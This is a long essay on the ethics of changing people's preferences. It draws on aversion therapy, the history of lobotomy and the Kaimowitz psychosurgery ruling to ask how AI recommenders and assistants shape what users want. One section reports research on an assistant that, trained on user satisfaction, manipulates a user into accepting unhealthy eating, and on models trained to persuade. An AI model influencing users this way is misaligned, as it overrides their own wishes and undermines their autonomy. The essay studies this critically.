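# What makes it legitimate for an AI to change a person's preferences

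## What it means to change someone's preferences

People's preferences change over their lives, often partly because of other people. Parents and advertisers try to shape what people want, as did surgeons, psychologists and prison officials in the twentieth century. Software that recommends, advises or converses can now shape it too. Some of these changes wrong the person affected, and two cases show how hard it is to say which ones do.

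A woman who has never cared for opera starts going with a friend who loves it. The friend explains the plots, lends her recordings and is good company in the interval. Two years later the woman buys tickets on her own. A man who drinks heavily enters a hospital, where the staff give him a drug that causes vomiting and have him swallow his favourite whisky as the nausea starts. After a few sessions the smell of whisky disgusts him. In both cases somebody else helped to produce the new preference, but few people would object to what the friend did, while many would want to know more about what the hospital did.

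The hospital treatment exists, and Elkins, Richards and colleagues (2017) followed 13 patients who had entered a ten-day programme of it at Schick Shadel Hospital in Seattle (*The Neurobiological Mechanism of Chemical Aversion (Emetic) Therapy for Alcohol Use Disorder*). The patients reported a change in the desire itself, with their average rating of how much they wanted alcohol falling from 4.46 before treatment to 0.00 after four sessions. A year later, 69 per cent reported that they were still sober. We can't tell from these figures how much the vomiting contributed, because the study had no control group, the patients also received counselling, and the lead author worked for the hospital.

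Unpleasantness cannot fully explain the difference between the cases, because people often accept painful medical treatment. Choice cannot fully explain it either, at least in any simple sense, because the man asked for the change and the woman never did.

### Preferences, beliefs and behaviour

A preference is a disposition to want or choose one thing over another. The term covers passing desires, settled tastes and deeply held values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as comparative, because it ranks one thing against another, and subjective, because it belongs to somebody. A belief is about how the world is, such as that whisky is stronger than beer, whereas liking whisky better is a preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses a wider definition that includes automatic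 likes and dislikes the person may be unaware of. This definition is useful for studying influence because some methods work mainly on automatic reactions.

A person's behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want. Suppose a heavy drinker turns down a glass of whisky at a party. He may believe the host has watered it, he may have to drive home, or his employer may have promised him a bonus for every sober month. In each case his behaviour has changed but his wish to drink has not, and he will probably drink again once he learns that the whisky is good, he leaves the car at home, or the bonus ends. After successful aversion therapy, he would turn down the glass because he no longer wants it, but his behaviour would look the same.

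In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no reference to mental states. On that definition the drinker's preference changes whenever his choice does, and the distinction disappears. Most economists did not go that far. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal obstacle to inferring desires from behavior, which is that an observer cannot determine both what a person prefers and how rationally the person pursues it without adding assumptions.

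Desire can also change before behaviour does. A man may lose his taste for whisky months before anybody next offers him one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 commentary on the draft European law, warns that an AI system could alter preferences with no immediate effect on behaviour and so escape rules that address only behaviour. Sometimes behaviour changes first and desire follows. The man who stays sober for the bonus may find after a year that he no longer misses the drink.

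People also have preferences about their preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug but wishes he did not want it. This unwilling addict can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work each day, but she does not endorse that desire, and on reflection would rather be a painter.

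A higher-order preference can be about how a preference changes as well as what it changes to. A drinker can want to lose his craving and still object to a doctor who removes it in secret. Both kinds of higher-order preference matter to the opening cases, though they do not count in the friend's favour. The man in the hospital wanted to stop wanting alcohol, while the woman probably had no view on whether she should like opera. Some people do go to concerts to acquire a taste, but they can hardly say in advance what they will come to hear in the music.

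### Five routes of influence

*Giving reasons* means offering a person something to consider. A doctor shows a drinker his liver tests, or a friend at the opera points out what the orchestra is playing beneath the soprano. The listener can ask questions, check the claim or reject it. Reasons often change a preference by changing a belief it rested on. They may also draw attention to a quality that the person then comes to like for itself.

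*Offering incentives* changes the consequences of an act. The employer's bonus rewards the man for staying sober, but he still decides whether the money is worth it. His underlying taste may stay the same, so behaviour under an incentive is weak evidence that someone's preferences have changed.

*Conditioning* changes reactions through repeated experience, and psychologists distinguish two forms. In classical conditioning, a neutral signal comes to produce a response because it has accompanied something that already produces one. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov rang a bell before feeding a dog, and after enough pairings the dog salivated at the bell. People learn especially easily to dislike flavours they associate with illness. Noba's *Conditioning and Learning*, a psychology teaching text, gives the example of cancer patients who come to dislike foods they ate shortly before chemotherapy,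 even though the drugs made them sick. A conditioned response fades if the signal keeps appearing alone, a process called extinction.

Reinforcement works on voluntary acts through their consequences. A rat that happens to press a lever and receives food will press it more often; if pressing brings a shock, it will press less. The food is a reinforcer and the shock a punisher. The same object, such as a sweet or a token, can be both an incentive and a reinforcer. An incentive influences a choice because the person expects a reward, whereas reinforcement builds up a tendency through rewards already received. Reward schemes usually do both.

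*Acting on the brain directly*, by surgery, electrical stimulation or drugs, can change a person's preferences without any learning. The person does not have to understand anything, or have any experience of the thing they come to like more or less. There may be an excellent reason for the treatment, but it does not work by giving the patient a reason to change their preferences.

*Controlling what a person sees* leaves their reasoning intact but selects the information they reason about. For example, a cafeteria manager can put fruit at eye level. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent death rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear the first figure. A recommender system is software that does this continuously, determining, as Brown puts it, what users see first and next. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites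 a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which altering the stream of posts shifted the emotions that users expressed. A shift in expressed emotion is different from a lasting change in preferences, but the experiment produced it without argument or direct contact.

People who arrange options to influence a choice are responsible for their purpose, even if some influence is unavoidable. Defenders of such arrangements point out that some option has to be at eye level. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) responds with the example of a passenger on a packed underground train. He is bound to bump into people, but that does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door as it closes.

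These routes mix in ordinary life, as they do in the opera case. The friend gave reasons and chose what the woman heard, and may also have conditioned her. Noba suggests that a person's favourite music might appeal to them through the same process that makes a dog salivate at a bell, and a pleasant evening in good company could teach someone to associate a Verdi chorus with pleasure. If so, conditioning alone doesn't distinguish what the friend did from what the hospital did.

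The role of the person's judgement is a better candidate. The woman can go alone, try a different composer, or ask her friend what she sees in a dull second act, and her liking may grow or fade with what she hears. The man's disgust doesn't depend on the merits of whisky in that way, since the same procedure might have turned him against orange juice. He used his judgement earlier, when he decided that he would be better off with the disgust. The legitimacy of the change therefore depends heavily on whether he really made that decision.

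### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation and consent

Rational persuasion is influence through reasons that the other person can assess. Coercion is influence by threat, or by withholding what a person is owed. Withholding matters in institutions, where staff control meals, blankets and visits. *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 US statement of research ethics, defines coercion more narrowly, as an overt threat of harm intended to obtain compliance, and treats improper offers separately as "undue influence".

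Manipulation is harder to define. It is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it, but philosophers disagree over whether its central feature is bypassing reason, trickery or pressure, and writers on AI disagree too. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers a user toward an objective hidden from that user. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) focuses instead on whose interests the influence serves. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) rejects secrecy as a requirement, since people can know exactly how someone is trying to influence them and still give in. Nagging is a problem for any definition that requires secrecy, because it is obvious to the person being nagged, yet most people would call at least some of it manipulative.

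Informed consent is agreement by a competent person who understands the proposal and is free to refuse. In medicine it replaced an older ethos of trusting the doctor to know best, and researchers became obliged to obtain it after abuses that included the Nazi experiments. An early report in Time magazine described emetic treatment at the Shadel Sanitarium in Seattle, where doctors had tried it on 827 alcoholics over five years. They first injected the patient, who did not know what the drug was, with emetine, which causes vomiting. He might well have agreed to be treated for drinking, but he could not have fully agreed to this treatment, and he might have falsely concluded that whisky itself now made him ill. A patient who knows about the drug and accepts it can undergo the same physical procedure without being deceived.

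### Legitimate and beneficial change

A change of preference is legitimate if it does not wrong the person whose preference changes, and beneficial if it leaves that person better off. The two often coincide, but neither proves the other. The uninformed patient's doctors would have deceived him even if he had stayed sober for life and been grateful. And the opera-goer may spend her savings on trips to Bayreuth and regret it, though her friend only shared an enthusiasm honestly.

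Gratitude afterwards is also doubtful evidence because the influence itself may have produced it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, an imaginary user with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewarded her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, content and free of guilt. Because of the assistant's influence, she now approves of an outcome that would have horrified her before.

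Always siding with the earlier self is no better, since it would condemn a good deal of education. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a second example, in which Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him, he will come to believe them and want more. The system should never show them if judged by his original preferences, but always should if judged by his later ones. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with something worthwhile, the influence would start to look welcome, even though the mathematical structure could stay the same. Judging whether a change was legitimate therefore requires knowing how it came about and what the person had agreed to, as well as what they wanted before and after.

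### Why AI raises the question, and why older cases help

Designers of AI systems usually treat preferences as something to learn and then satisfy. A recommender system learns from clicks and viewing time, and developers train chatbots partly on which answers people rate highly. But recommendations and answers also help to form people's tastes, so later clicks partly reflect earlier recommendations. Franklin and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop between preference and behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues show that training can reward a system for changing people in ways they may not want. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the long-run danger that a system's own objectives turn into the user's wishes through prolonged interaction. This is hard to detect from users' responses,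 because a click carries almost no information about which preferences a person wants to have. Training can also target influence directly. Studies collected in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that training models on whether users were convinced made the models more persuasive.

With a commercial feed, it is often hard to establish that anyone meant to change a taste, or that a taste changed at all. The surgeons, psychologists and prison officials of the last century are easier to study because they said openly that they meant to change people, and courts, commissions and other outsiders examined what they did. *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification* (1974), a 651-page US Senate study, found that several federal departments and agencies were funding or otherwise sanctioning research on changing behaviour without effective review or standards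 for taking part. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since many of the older programmes held their subjects in hospitals or prisons and used obvious methods, while a feed reaches billions of people who can close it whenever they like. But the judges and commissioners had to decide, for actual patients and prisoners, when a change of desire wronged somebody even if the treatment worked.

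## Lobotomy from 1935 to the 1950s

Lobotomy was the first brain operation that doctors used widely to change how people felt and behaved. They cut nerve fibres connecting the frontal lobes, which lie behind the forehead, to the rest of the brain. Doctors in the United States performed about 40,000 lobotomies, most of them in the ten years after 1945, according to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977). Hardly anyone outside the profession reviewed the work at the time, so much of the evidence comes from the doctors who operated, hospital discharge figures and families.

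### From Lisbon to the ice pick

In the 1930s John Fulton and Carlyle Jacobsen of Yale University trained two chimpanzees to solve problems for food. The animals became agitated and aggressive when they failed. Fulton and Jacobsen then removed the front part of the chimpanzees' frontal lobes. Failure no longer upset the animals after that, though they did slightly worse on the tests. According to the encyclopedia entry *Psychosurgery, Medical and Historical Aspects of*, the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz heard about this at a London meeting in 1935. A few months later he and the neurosurgeon Almeida Lima began operating on psychiatric patients. They made two holes in the skull, three centimetres from the midline, and injected alcohol to destroy the brain tissue underneath. Later they cut the fibres with a wire loop instead. Moniz supposed that mental illness came from faulty nerve connections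 formed over years, and that better ones might grow once he had cut the faulty ones.

Moniz reported that 14 of his first 20 patients improved. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) counts seven of these as complete remissions and seven as mild improvements. In *Prefrontal Leucotomy in the Treatment of Mental Disorders* (1937), Moniz called leucotomy, his name for the procedure, "a simple operation, always safe". He cited no adverse events, which a later review, *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*, treats as a reason to doubt his figures. The Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt had destroyed strips of brain tissue in excitable patients half a century earlier, but he stopped after vigorous opposition. Moniz's results, by contrast, encouraged doctors around the world to copy him.

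Walter Freeman, an American neurologist, and James Watts, a neurosurgeon, brought the operation to the United States in 1936 and renamed it lobotomy. Their first patient, Alice Hammatt, suffered from depression. Six days after surgery she was disoriented, agitated and having trouble with language, but the operation was still considered a success. In what became their standard method, Watts drilled a hole in each side of the skull, inserted a blunt, narrow knife and swept it through the fibres while Freeman told him how to move it. Allen (2019) writes that neither man could see what the knife was cutting. Her account, *An obsession, a hobby or an expiation?*, is about the lobotomy that Freeman performed on her mother.

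This method needed a neurosurgeon and a hospital, which made it expensive. Freeman wanted an operation that could empty the back wards of the state mental hospitals, and he adopted a route through the eye socket that an Italian surgeon, Amarro Fiamberti, had described. He first used it on 17 January 1946, in his Washington office, on a housewife named Ellen Ionesco. Wyoming Public Media's *My Lobotomy* (2005), the text of a radio documentary, describes the steps. Freeman made the patient unconscious with electroshock. He pushed a sharp instrument like an ice pick above the eyeball and through the socket into the frontal lobe, moved it back and forth, and then did the same on the other side.

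A transorbital lobotomy, as Freeman called it, took 10 to 15 minutes and cost a few hundred dollars at most. He performed 228 of them in 12 days in West Virginia in 1952. Watts thought the procedure beneath the dignity of neurosurgery, and the two men stopped working together over it. They had begun with lobotomy as a last resort, but as the operation became cheaper, Freeman came to recommend the transorbital version at the first signs of mental illness.

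### What the operation did to wanting

Freeman thought that overactive emotions caused mental illness and that he could cut them away. Some of the clearest evidence that lobotomy did reduce emotion comes from patients who had it for physical pain. In *Award ceremony speech*, which presented Moniz's Nobel Prize in 1949, Olivecrona explained that these patients could still feel their pain and would admit to it when asked, but no longer cared about it. They had lost the wish to be rid of the pain, though their sensations and their beliefs about their bodies had stayed the same.

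Lobotomy could not be aimed at a single desire, as vomiting treatment for alcoholism is, and patients lost some of the feeling behind a great many of their desires. For Ellen Ionesco this seems to have been a relief. Her daughter remembered her as violently suicidal before the operation and said that this stopped at once: "It was just peace." Anna Ruth Channels, whom Freeman lobotomised in 1950 for severe headaches, lost the headaches and stopped worrying, as Freeman had promised. But her daughter said that she had the mind of a child, and that if neighbours were having a gathering she would walk in and sit down.

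Other patients lost the ability to plan or to start things. Freeman operated on Allen's mother, Gretchen Reb, in July 1950, when she was 33. Some weeks later she took her two children to the station with very little luggage and boarded a train to her own mother's home without buying tickets. She didn't remember until Chicago that she hadn't told her husband. She talked of getting a job but did nothing about it. She eventually worked again, as a waitress, and taught disabled children to swim, but Allen's aunt said that she had lost her "sparkle". *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of hospitals in Devon, quotes a medical verdict that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality".

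Rosemary Kennedy, a sister of the future president John F. Kennedy, had mild learning disabilities when Freeman and Watts lobotomized her in 1941. The operation left her severely impaired, and she spent her last 57 years in a home in Wisconsin. According to a historian cited in The Independent, her mother did not learn of the lobotomy for two decades.

Freeman was open with colleagues about the damage he was causing. In a short editorial, *Brain damaging therapeutics*, Freeman (1941) compared lobotomy with the shock treatments of the day and observed that the more a treatment injured the brain, the more likely psychotic symptoms were to go away. He suggested that a mentally ill patient might think more clearly with "less brain in actual operation".

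Freeman received thousands of letters from grateful patients. Some surely had good reason to be grateful, but others may have lost the ability to be bothered by what the operation had done to them, and the patients it had harmed most were probably the least able to write.

### Howard Dully

In 1960, Freeman performed a lobotomy on Howard Dully, a 12-year-old Californian boy. Howard's mother had died when he was five, and his stepmother, Lou Dully, told Freeman that she was afraid of Howard. Freeman's detailed notes record her complaints that the boy did not react to love or punishment, objected to going to bed, daydreamed, and turned on the lights in broad daylight. Howard's father said that other doctors had probably already told her the boy was normal. Freeman diagnosed schizophrenia dating from the age of four.

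On 30 November Mrs Dully came to tell Freeman that she could barely endure things any longer. He told her that the family should consider "changing Howard's personality" by transorbital lobotomy. She replied that it was up to her husband and that Freeman would have to talk him into it. By 3 December both parents had agreed, and Freeman suggested that they tell Howard nothing. In his memoir, *My Lobotomy*, Howard recalls Freeman telling him that he was going in for some "tests". The operation took ten minutes and cost 200 dollars.

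Freeman told Howard the truth in early January, two and a half weeks after the operation. "He took it without a quiver," Freeman noted, adding that the boy sat quietly, grinning most of the time and offering nothing. Freeman thought the improvement remarkable. But if lobotomy blunts distress, Howard would probably have taken the news calmly whether or not anyone had wronged him.

Dully's stepmother still did not want him at home, and he became a ward of the state. He spent years between juvenile hall, a state mental hospital and a special school, and later drank, took drugs and committed petty crimes. At about 45 he put his life in order, and he became a school bus driver. Hank Greely, reviewing Dully's memoir in Stanford Law School's *Book Note* (2009), reports that a brain scan showed damage so severe that researchers would have expected it to leave him completely incompetent. They could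 explain his recovery only by the adaptability of a young brain. Dully said he would never know what he had lost.

Much of this comes from Howard Dully, who had good reason to resent his stepmother, but Freeman's notes are damaging on their own. Nearly all the complaints in them are about how hard the boy was to live with, and they came from his stepmother, who wanted the operation. His father consented to it, but no one asked Howard. More than forty years later, his father told him, "I got manipulated, pure and simple."

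### Who agreed, and why the operation spread

Adults did not always have much more say. Gretchen Reb consented three days after meeting Freeman, but her daughter believes she did it to win back her husband, who had told her he no longer wanted her. He assured his parents that an operation could not change a person's whole personality, so he can hardly have understood what he was arranging. Roman Tritz, a bomber pilot in the Second World War, fought off the orderlies who came for him at a veterans' hospital. According to his account in History News Network, they came back on 1 July 1953 and the doctors operated.

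Tritz was one of roughly 2,000 veterans whom the US government is known to have lobotomised. Advisory Board's *Thousands of military veterans were lobotomized after WWII* (2013), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, counts 1,930 at 50 hospitals between April 1947 and September 1950. Most had diagnoses such as depression or schizophrenia, but the hospitals occasionally operated on people they had identified as homosexual, treating a preference as an illness.

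Lobotomy spread so fast after the war partly because there were so many disturbed veterans. State hospitals were already overcrowded and short of money, and they had no treatment that worked for most of their patients. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* lists the causes historian Elliot Valenstein gives in *Great and Desperate Cures*, including desperate families, ambitious doctors, the cost of keeping patients, and the readiness of clinicians and journalists to believe the doctors who performed lobotomies. Freeman cultivated reporters and operated in front of audiences, and some newspapers described lobotomy as easier than curing a toothache. Many psychiatrists had misgivings, but Allen says they did not air them in public.

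In 1949 Moniz received the Nobel Prize. Olivecrona called leucotomy one of the most important discoveries ever made in psychiatric therapy. He conceded that it changed the personality, but said this might matter little in patients who were already complete invalids. For other patients, he wanted doctors to be very strict about when they operated. Over the next few years American doctors performed about 5,000 lobotomies a year. Many of the operators were travelling physicians with no training in neurosurgery. Freeman alone performed or supervised more than 3,500 before he retired.

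### Counting quiet patients as cured

Freeman's motto was "Lobotomy gets them home", according to EBSCO's *Walter Freeman*, and he measured success largely by whether it did. In *Frontal Lobotomy 1936-1956*, his follow-up of 3,000 patients, he reported that five to ten years after a prefrontal operation, about 70 per cent of patients with schizophrenia, 80 per cent of those with mood disorders and 90 per cent of those with neuroses were living outside hospital. The share living outside hospital was twice as high among private patients as among state hospital patients, which suggests that it depended heavily on how ill people had been beforehand and whether they had a home to go to. Allen writes that only about a third of Freeman's patients could work outside the home.

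Her mother's case shows what such figures can conceal. Gretchen Reb was looking after her children when Freeman met her. About six months after the operation she entered a mental hospital in Iowa, where she stayed until October 1952. Freeman wanted to lobotomise her a second time, but the hospital's superintendent refused. Freeman visited her in 1959, took a photograph in which she looks happy, and considered her one of his successes. She was living outside hospital by then, as she had been before he operated, but Allen credits the Iowa hospital with her recovery.

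Counting discharges was a defensible way to measure results, because anyone could check whether a patient had gone home. Hare (1952), in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy*, followed every patient who had the operation at the Bristol mental hospitals in its first decade there, and accepted another psychiatrist's criticism that words like "improved" were vague and subjective. A year after surgery, about 30 per cent of his patients were out of hospital, 35 per cent were still inside but improved, and 31 per cent were unchanged or, in two cases, worse. Five had died as a direct result of the operation. But Hare admitted that discharge rates had always varied widely between hospitals and decades, probably with fashions in diagnosis and the enthusiasm of the staff. He had no control group, and thought it was probably too late for anyone to run a proper trial.

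Unlike discharge, which usually matters to the patient, a quiet ward matters most to the staff. Olivecrona said that nursing the patients who did not recover would be "much simplified" because the hospital could now keep them in a quiet ward. Doctors in Devon reported benefits for patients and staff together. Freeman himself acknowledged that some hospitals used lobotomy more to control disturbed behaviour than to discharge patients.

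After a lobotomy, a patient might be quiet because her terror had gone or because she no longer had the initiative to complain. The two looked much the same to the nurses, and the hospital could record her as "improved" in either case. The hospital gained from her quietness both ways, even though the second left her worse off. To tell the cases apart, someone would have had to find out what she had wanted before the operation and whether she could still pursue it.

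### The case for the operators

Lobotomy's defenders start with how bad the alternatives were. Many patients had spent years in filthy, crowded institutions with no prospect of leaving, and Valenstein, a critic of the operation, accepts that there was no other way to treat seriously ill people. He describes some of the results as tragic, some as excellent and many as in between.

The few controlled comparisons also give the defenders some support. One group of doctors compared lobotomised patients with others they had selected for surgery but whose families had refused. About 37 per cent of the first group went home, against 2 per cent of the second. Families who refused may have differed in other ways, including how ready they were to have a relative back. In *Effects of Prefrontal Lobotomy on Patients with Severe Chronic Schizophrenia*, researchers matched patients closely by symptoms and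 found that severely ill people tended to improve with or without surgery, but those who had it improved more often and were less anxious. The review *Frontal Leukotomy and Related Psychosurgical Procedures in the Era Before Antipsychotics (1935-1954)* reports that the long-term controlled studies gave mixed results, but calls the use of the operation understandable at a time when psychosis had no effective treatment.

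The lack of effective treatments is a reasonable defence of operating on a suicidal woman or on a man who had spent ten years in a locked ward in constant fear. It is a weak defence of operating on Anna Ruth Channels, who had headaches, or on Howard Dully, who was lobotomised several years after effective drugs had arrived. It also does not excuse the failure to tell patients what they could lose.

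### Why it declined

Chlorpromazine, the first widely used antipsychotic, appeared in 1952 and reached American hospitals in the mid-1950s. It calmed agitated patients and reduced their psychotic symptoms without surgery. Reports of lobotomy's side effects were accumulating at the same time, and by the late 1950s the number of operations had fallen sharply. The drug also made patients easier to manage, so hospitals could switch to it without changing how they judged success.

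Some doctors turned against lobotomy because of what it took from people. Traverse City State Hospital in Michigan hired Jack Ferguson for his skill at transorbital lobotomy, and he arrived in 1954 to run a ward of 1,000 women. According to *Therapeutic Sociality*, he gave up the operation because he decided it was not worth the loss of creativity, initiative and concern for the future. He had once been a psychiatric patient himself and was grateful that nobody had lobotomised him.

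Formal oversight had little to do with the decline of lobotomy in the United States. Most doctors performed lobotomies as ordinary treatment, with no research plan for a committee to examine. In 1960 Freeman could still operate on a child with the agreement of two parents. He kept operating until February 1967, when his patient Helen Mortenson died of a brain haemorrhage. By then other surgeons were making smaller and more precise cuts, and their work eventually brought psychosurgery before a court and a national commission.

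## Psychosurgery before a Michigan court and a national commission

By the 1960s surgeons knew more about which brain regions regulate emotion, and they aimed smaller cuts at those regions. Most of their patients had severe depression, anxiety or obsessions, but a few doctors thought similar methods might help violent people.

### The dispute over violence

In September 1967, after riots in Detroit, the neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin published a letter in the Journal of the American Medical Association. In an extract reprinted in the Harvard Crimson's *A Mental Block*, they accepted that poverty, unemployment and slum housing lay behind the riots, but suggested that these obvious causes might have hidden others, including "brain dysfunction in the rioters". Science for the People's *Violence Center* quotes them asking why most people in the slums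 did not riot if slum conditions alone were to blame.

That question can be answered without neurology. People on the same street differ in age, temperament, friends and where they are when a riot starts, and none of these differences is a disease. Mark and Ervin nevertheless expanded on the idea in their 1970 book *Violence and the Brain*, which described brain surgery as a treatment for violent behaviour.

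Peter Breggin, a psychiatrist in Washington, led the opposition. In February 1972 Congressman Cornelius Gallagher published Breggin's survey of recent operations in the Congressional Record, and Breggin then gave his data to the Associated Press, according to Reason's *Taking on the Mind Killers*. He warned that lobotomy was returning, that surgeons were destroying normal tissue without scientific justification, and that the state would use the operations against black people, women and dissidents. News that three prisoners at Vacaville in California had undergone psychosurgery made Breggin's warning more believable, and in February 1973 Ebony magazine brought the warning to a large black readership. Lehmann, in *Perspectives in Psychosurgery*, complained that attacks like Breggin's were so emotional that they sometimes departed from the facts.

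Ervin replied that surgery would be a poor way to control a population because it takes elaborate equipment and trained staff, whereas a government could drug people cheaply and in secret. Willard Gaylin, a psychiatrist who headed the Hastings Institute, told a Senate committee that a would-be dictator would do better with television and compulsory schooling. Both replies address the fear of mass control, but not the danger to a prisoner or mental patient whom the state already holds and could operate on individually.

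In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published figures that give little support to the charge that surgeons were singling out minorities. Among 600 patients of the most active American psychosurgeons, one was black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic. The surgeons supplied these figures themselves, but the pattern is plausible, since private psychiatrists with middle-class clients referred most of the patients. Jesse Barber, a black neurosurgeon at Howard University, worried that the campaign against psychosurgery was keeping black patients from an operation that might help them, though he opposed using it on prisoners.

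### John Doe and the Lafayette Clinic

The first legal challenge to psychosurgery in the United States concerned a man whom Michigan had held for 17 years without trying him for any crime. In 1954 prosecutors charged him with murdering a student nurse at Kalamazoo State Hospital, where he was a patient, and then raping her. In January 1955 a court committed him to Ionia State Hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath". Michigan repealed the law used to commit him in 1968 but kept him confined. The Wayne County Circuit Court's *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973) calls him John Doe, though his name, Louis Smith, came out during the proceedings.

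In 1972 Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, doctors at the state's Lafayette Clinic, proposed a study of "uncontrollable aggression" in 24 men confined under the same law. They planned to operate on the amygdalas of some of the men, structures deep in the brain involved in fear and anger. The others would take cyproterone acetate, a drug that counteracts male hormones. The doctors wanted to know whether either treatment could control male aggression in an institution and give the patient lasting relief. A treatment can achieve one of these aims without the other, as had happened in the lobotomy wards. The state legislature voted $228,000 for the work.

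Doe signed a consent form on 27 October 1972. According to the form, surgeons would first put fine wires into his brain to record its electrical activity, then pass weak currents through them to look for a spot that triggered violence or unlawful sexual behaviour. The currents might make him want to commit an aggressive or sexual act, but enough people would be present to control him. If the surgeons found a small disturbed area, they would destroy it with a current; if it was larger, they would cut it out; and if they found nothing abnormal, they would withdraw the wires. The listed risks included infection, bleeding, paralysis, difficulty in speaking and thinking, and death. The form did not mention apathy or blunted emotions, which the judges later counted among the main effects of psychosurgery.

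The form also had Doe state that years of conventional treatment had failed to control his outbursts of rage. Andrew Watson, a psychiatrist who read Doe's whole history, testified that he would be "very hard-pressed" to find one episode of uncontrollable anger in it. *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a law-review comment on the case, points out that the doctors had written their plan before they knew of Doe, and concludes that his treatment came second to their research.

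Rodin set up two three-person committees to review the project. A scientific committee under Elliot Luby approved the procedure. A human rights committee, made up of a professor of law and psychiatry, a Catholic priest and an accountant, considered the validity of Doe's consent and also gave its approval. By then the doctors had searched the state's mental health system and found no other suitable candidate for surgery, but Rodin prepared to go ahead with Doe anyway.

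He did so over the objection of Vernon Mark, a leading advocate of surgery for violence, who thought the Michigan plan went beyond the evidence. Rodin visited Mark in Boston in August 1972 and told him that the clinic would operate on men who did not have epilepsy. According to Rodin's memo, Mark was extremely concerned and said that they had no ethical right to do it. Rodin retorted that Mark's own book had misled him by linking human aggression to seizures in the amygdala on evidence from epileptic patients alone.

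Gabe Kaimowitz, a lawyer at Michigan Legal Services, heard about the project in early January 1973, days before the surgeons were due to implant the wires. He told the Detroit Free Press and filed a lawsuit. Gordon Yudashkin, the director of the state's mental health department, cut off the funding after newspapers took up the story. The doctors dropped the study, though at the trial they defended it as scientifically and ethically sound. In March the court held that Doe's detention was unconstitutional and ordered his release after Watson said he could safely live outside.

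On 12 January, while Doe was waiting for the electrodes, a member of the human rights committee asked whether he would want surgery if he were free. He said yes, if tests showed it would help, and added that surgery would be "a step in obtaining my release". After his release, he withdrew his consent. This reversal is what one would expect if he had agreed because he was confined, but it does not prove that he had, because he may have learned more about the risks during the trial.

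### Competence, knowledge and voluntariness

The three judges continued with the case after Doe's release because nothing prevented the state from reviving the project. In July 1973 they ruled that neither an involuntarily detained adult nor his guardian could validly consent to experimental brain surgery to improve behaviour. They considered only patients who had a demonstrable brain abnormality, whom established treatments had failed, and whose behaviour either tormented them or was so disruptive that they could not live safely with others.

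The judges' answer depended partly on how dangerous and uncertain the operation was. Specialists described the amygdala as nine to fourteen separate structures, some with competing functions, and could not reliably locate some of those functions. Surgery there might make a patient placid or increase his rage. Every witness agreed that psychosurgery gave no assurance that a dangerously violent person could return to the community. The judges held that the more dangerous, intrusive and experimental a procedure is, the more closely a court should examine the patient's consent. They required Doe's consent to be competent, knowing and voluntary, standards they took from the Nuremberg Code, which a tribunal had set out in judging Nazi doctors.

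The court defined competence as the ability to understand rationally the procedure, its risks and other relevant information. Doe may well have met this standard. The study accepted only men with an IQ of at least 80, and the judges accepted that a detained patient could be "intellectually competent". But they held that long confinement had weakened Doe's capacity to decide. Hospital staff made most decisions for their patients, and Doe testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he preferred. The judges thought that life in an institution deprives people of the support they need to maintain their sense of self-worth and to value an intact body and mind.

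The doctors could not give Doe the knowledge that consent requires because they lacked it themselves. According to evidence at the trial, nobody had used depth electrodes on a person without epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or another major neurological disorder. Researchers could still have learned more from animals or from safer studies of people. The judges concluded that this uncertainty made knowing consent "literally impossible".

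The judges found voluntariness the hardest requirement to reconcile with confinement. Doe did not know how long the state would hold him, and his release might depend on co-operating with the people who proposed the surgery. The hospital also controlled small things that had come to matter a great deal, such as whether he could have a lamp in his room or go for a picnic with his family. He testified that he had agreed partly to show the doctors that he was co-operative. Yudashkin, the head of the department that ran the hospitals, acknowledged that confined patients tend to tell doctors what they think the doctors want to hear.

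All of this could affect Doe without anyone threatening him. Watson was reluctant to use the word "coercion" because it implied deliberate pressure. He said that patients at Ionia would try almost anything to improve their situation, which was a perfectly normal desire. But the judges called the institution "inherently coercive" and held that such patients could not reason as equals with the doctors and administrators who controlled their lives.

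The doctors' lawyer argued that this reasoning would also rule out consent by ordinary patients. He said any competent doctor can get almost any patient to agree to almost anything, since sick people are under stress and don't want to make complicated medical decisions. He wanted courts to look at what the doctor had told the patient in each case. The judges replied that if free patients could not give informed consent to ordinary surgery, detained patients certainly could not give it to an experiment. They did not accept the premise, though, and said that even a detained patient could consent to an established operation.

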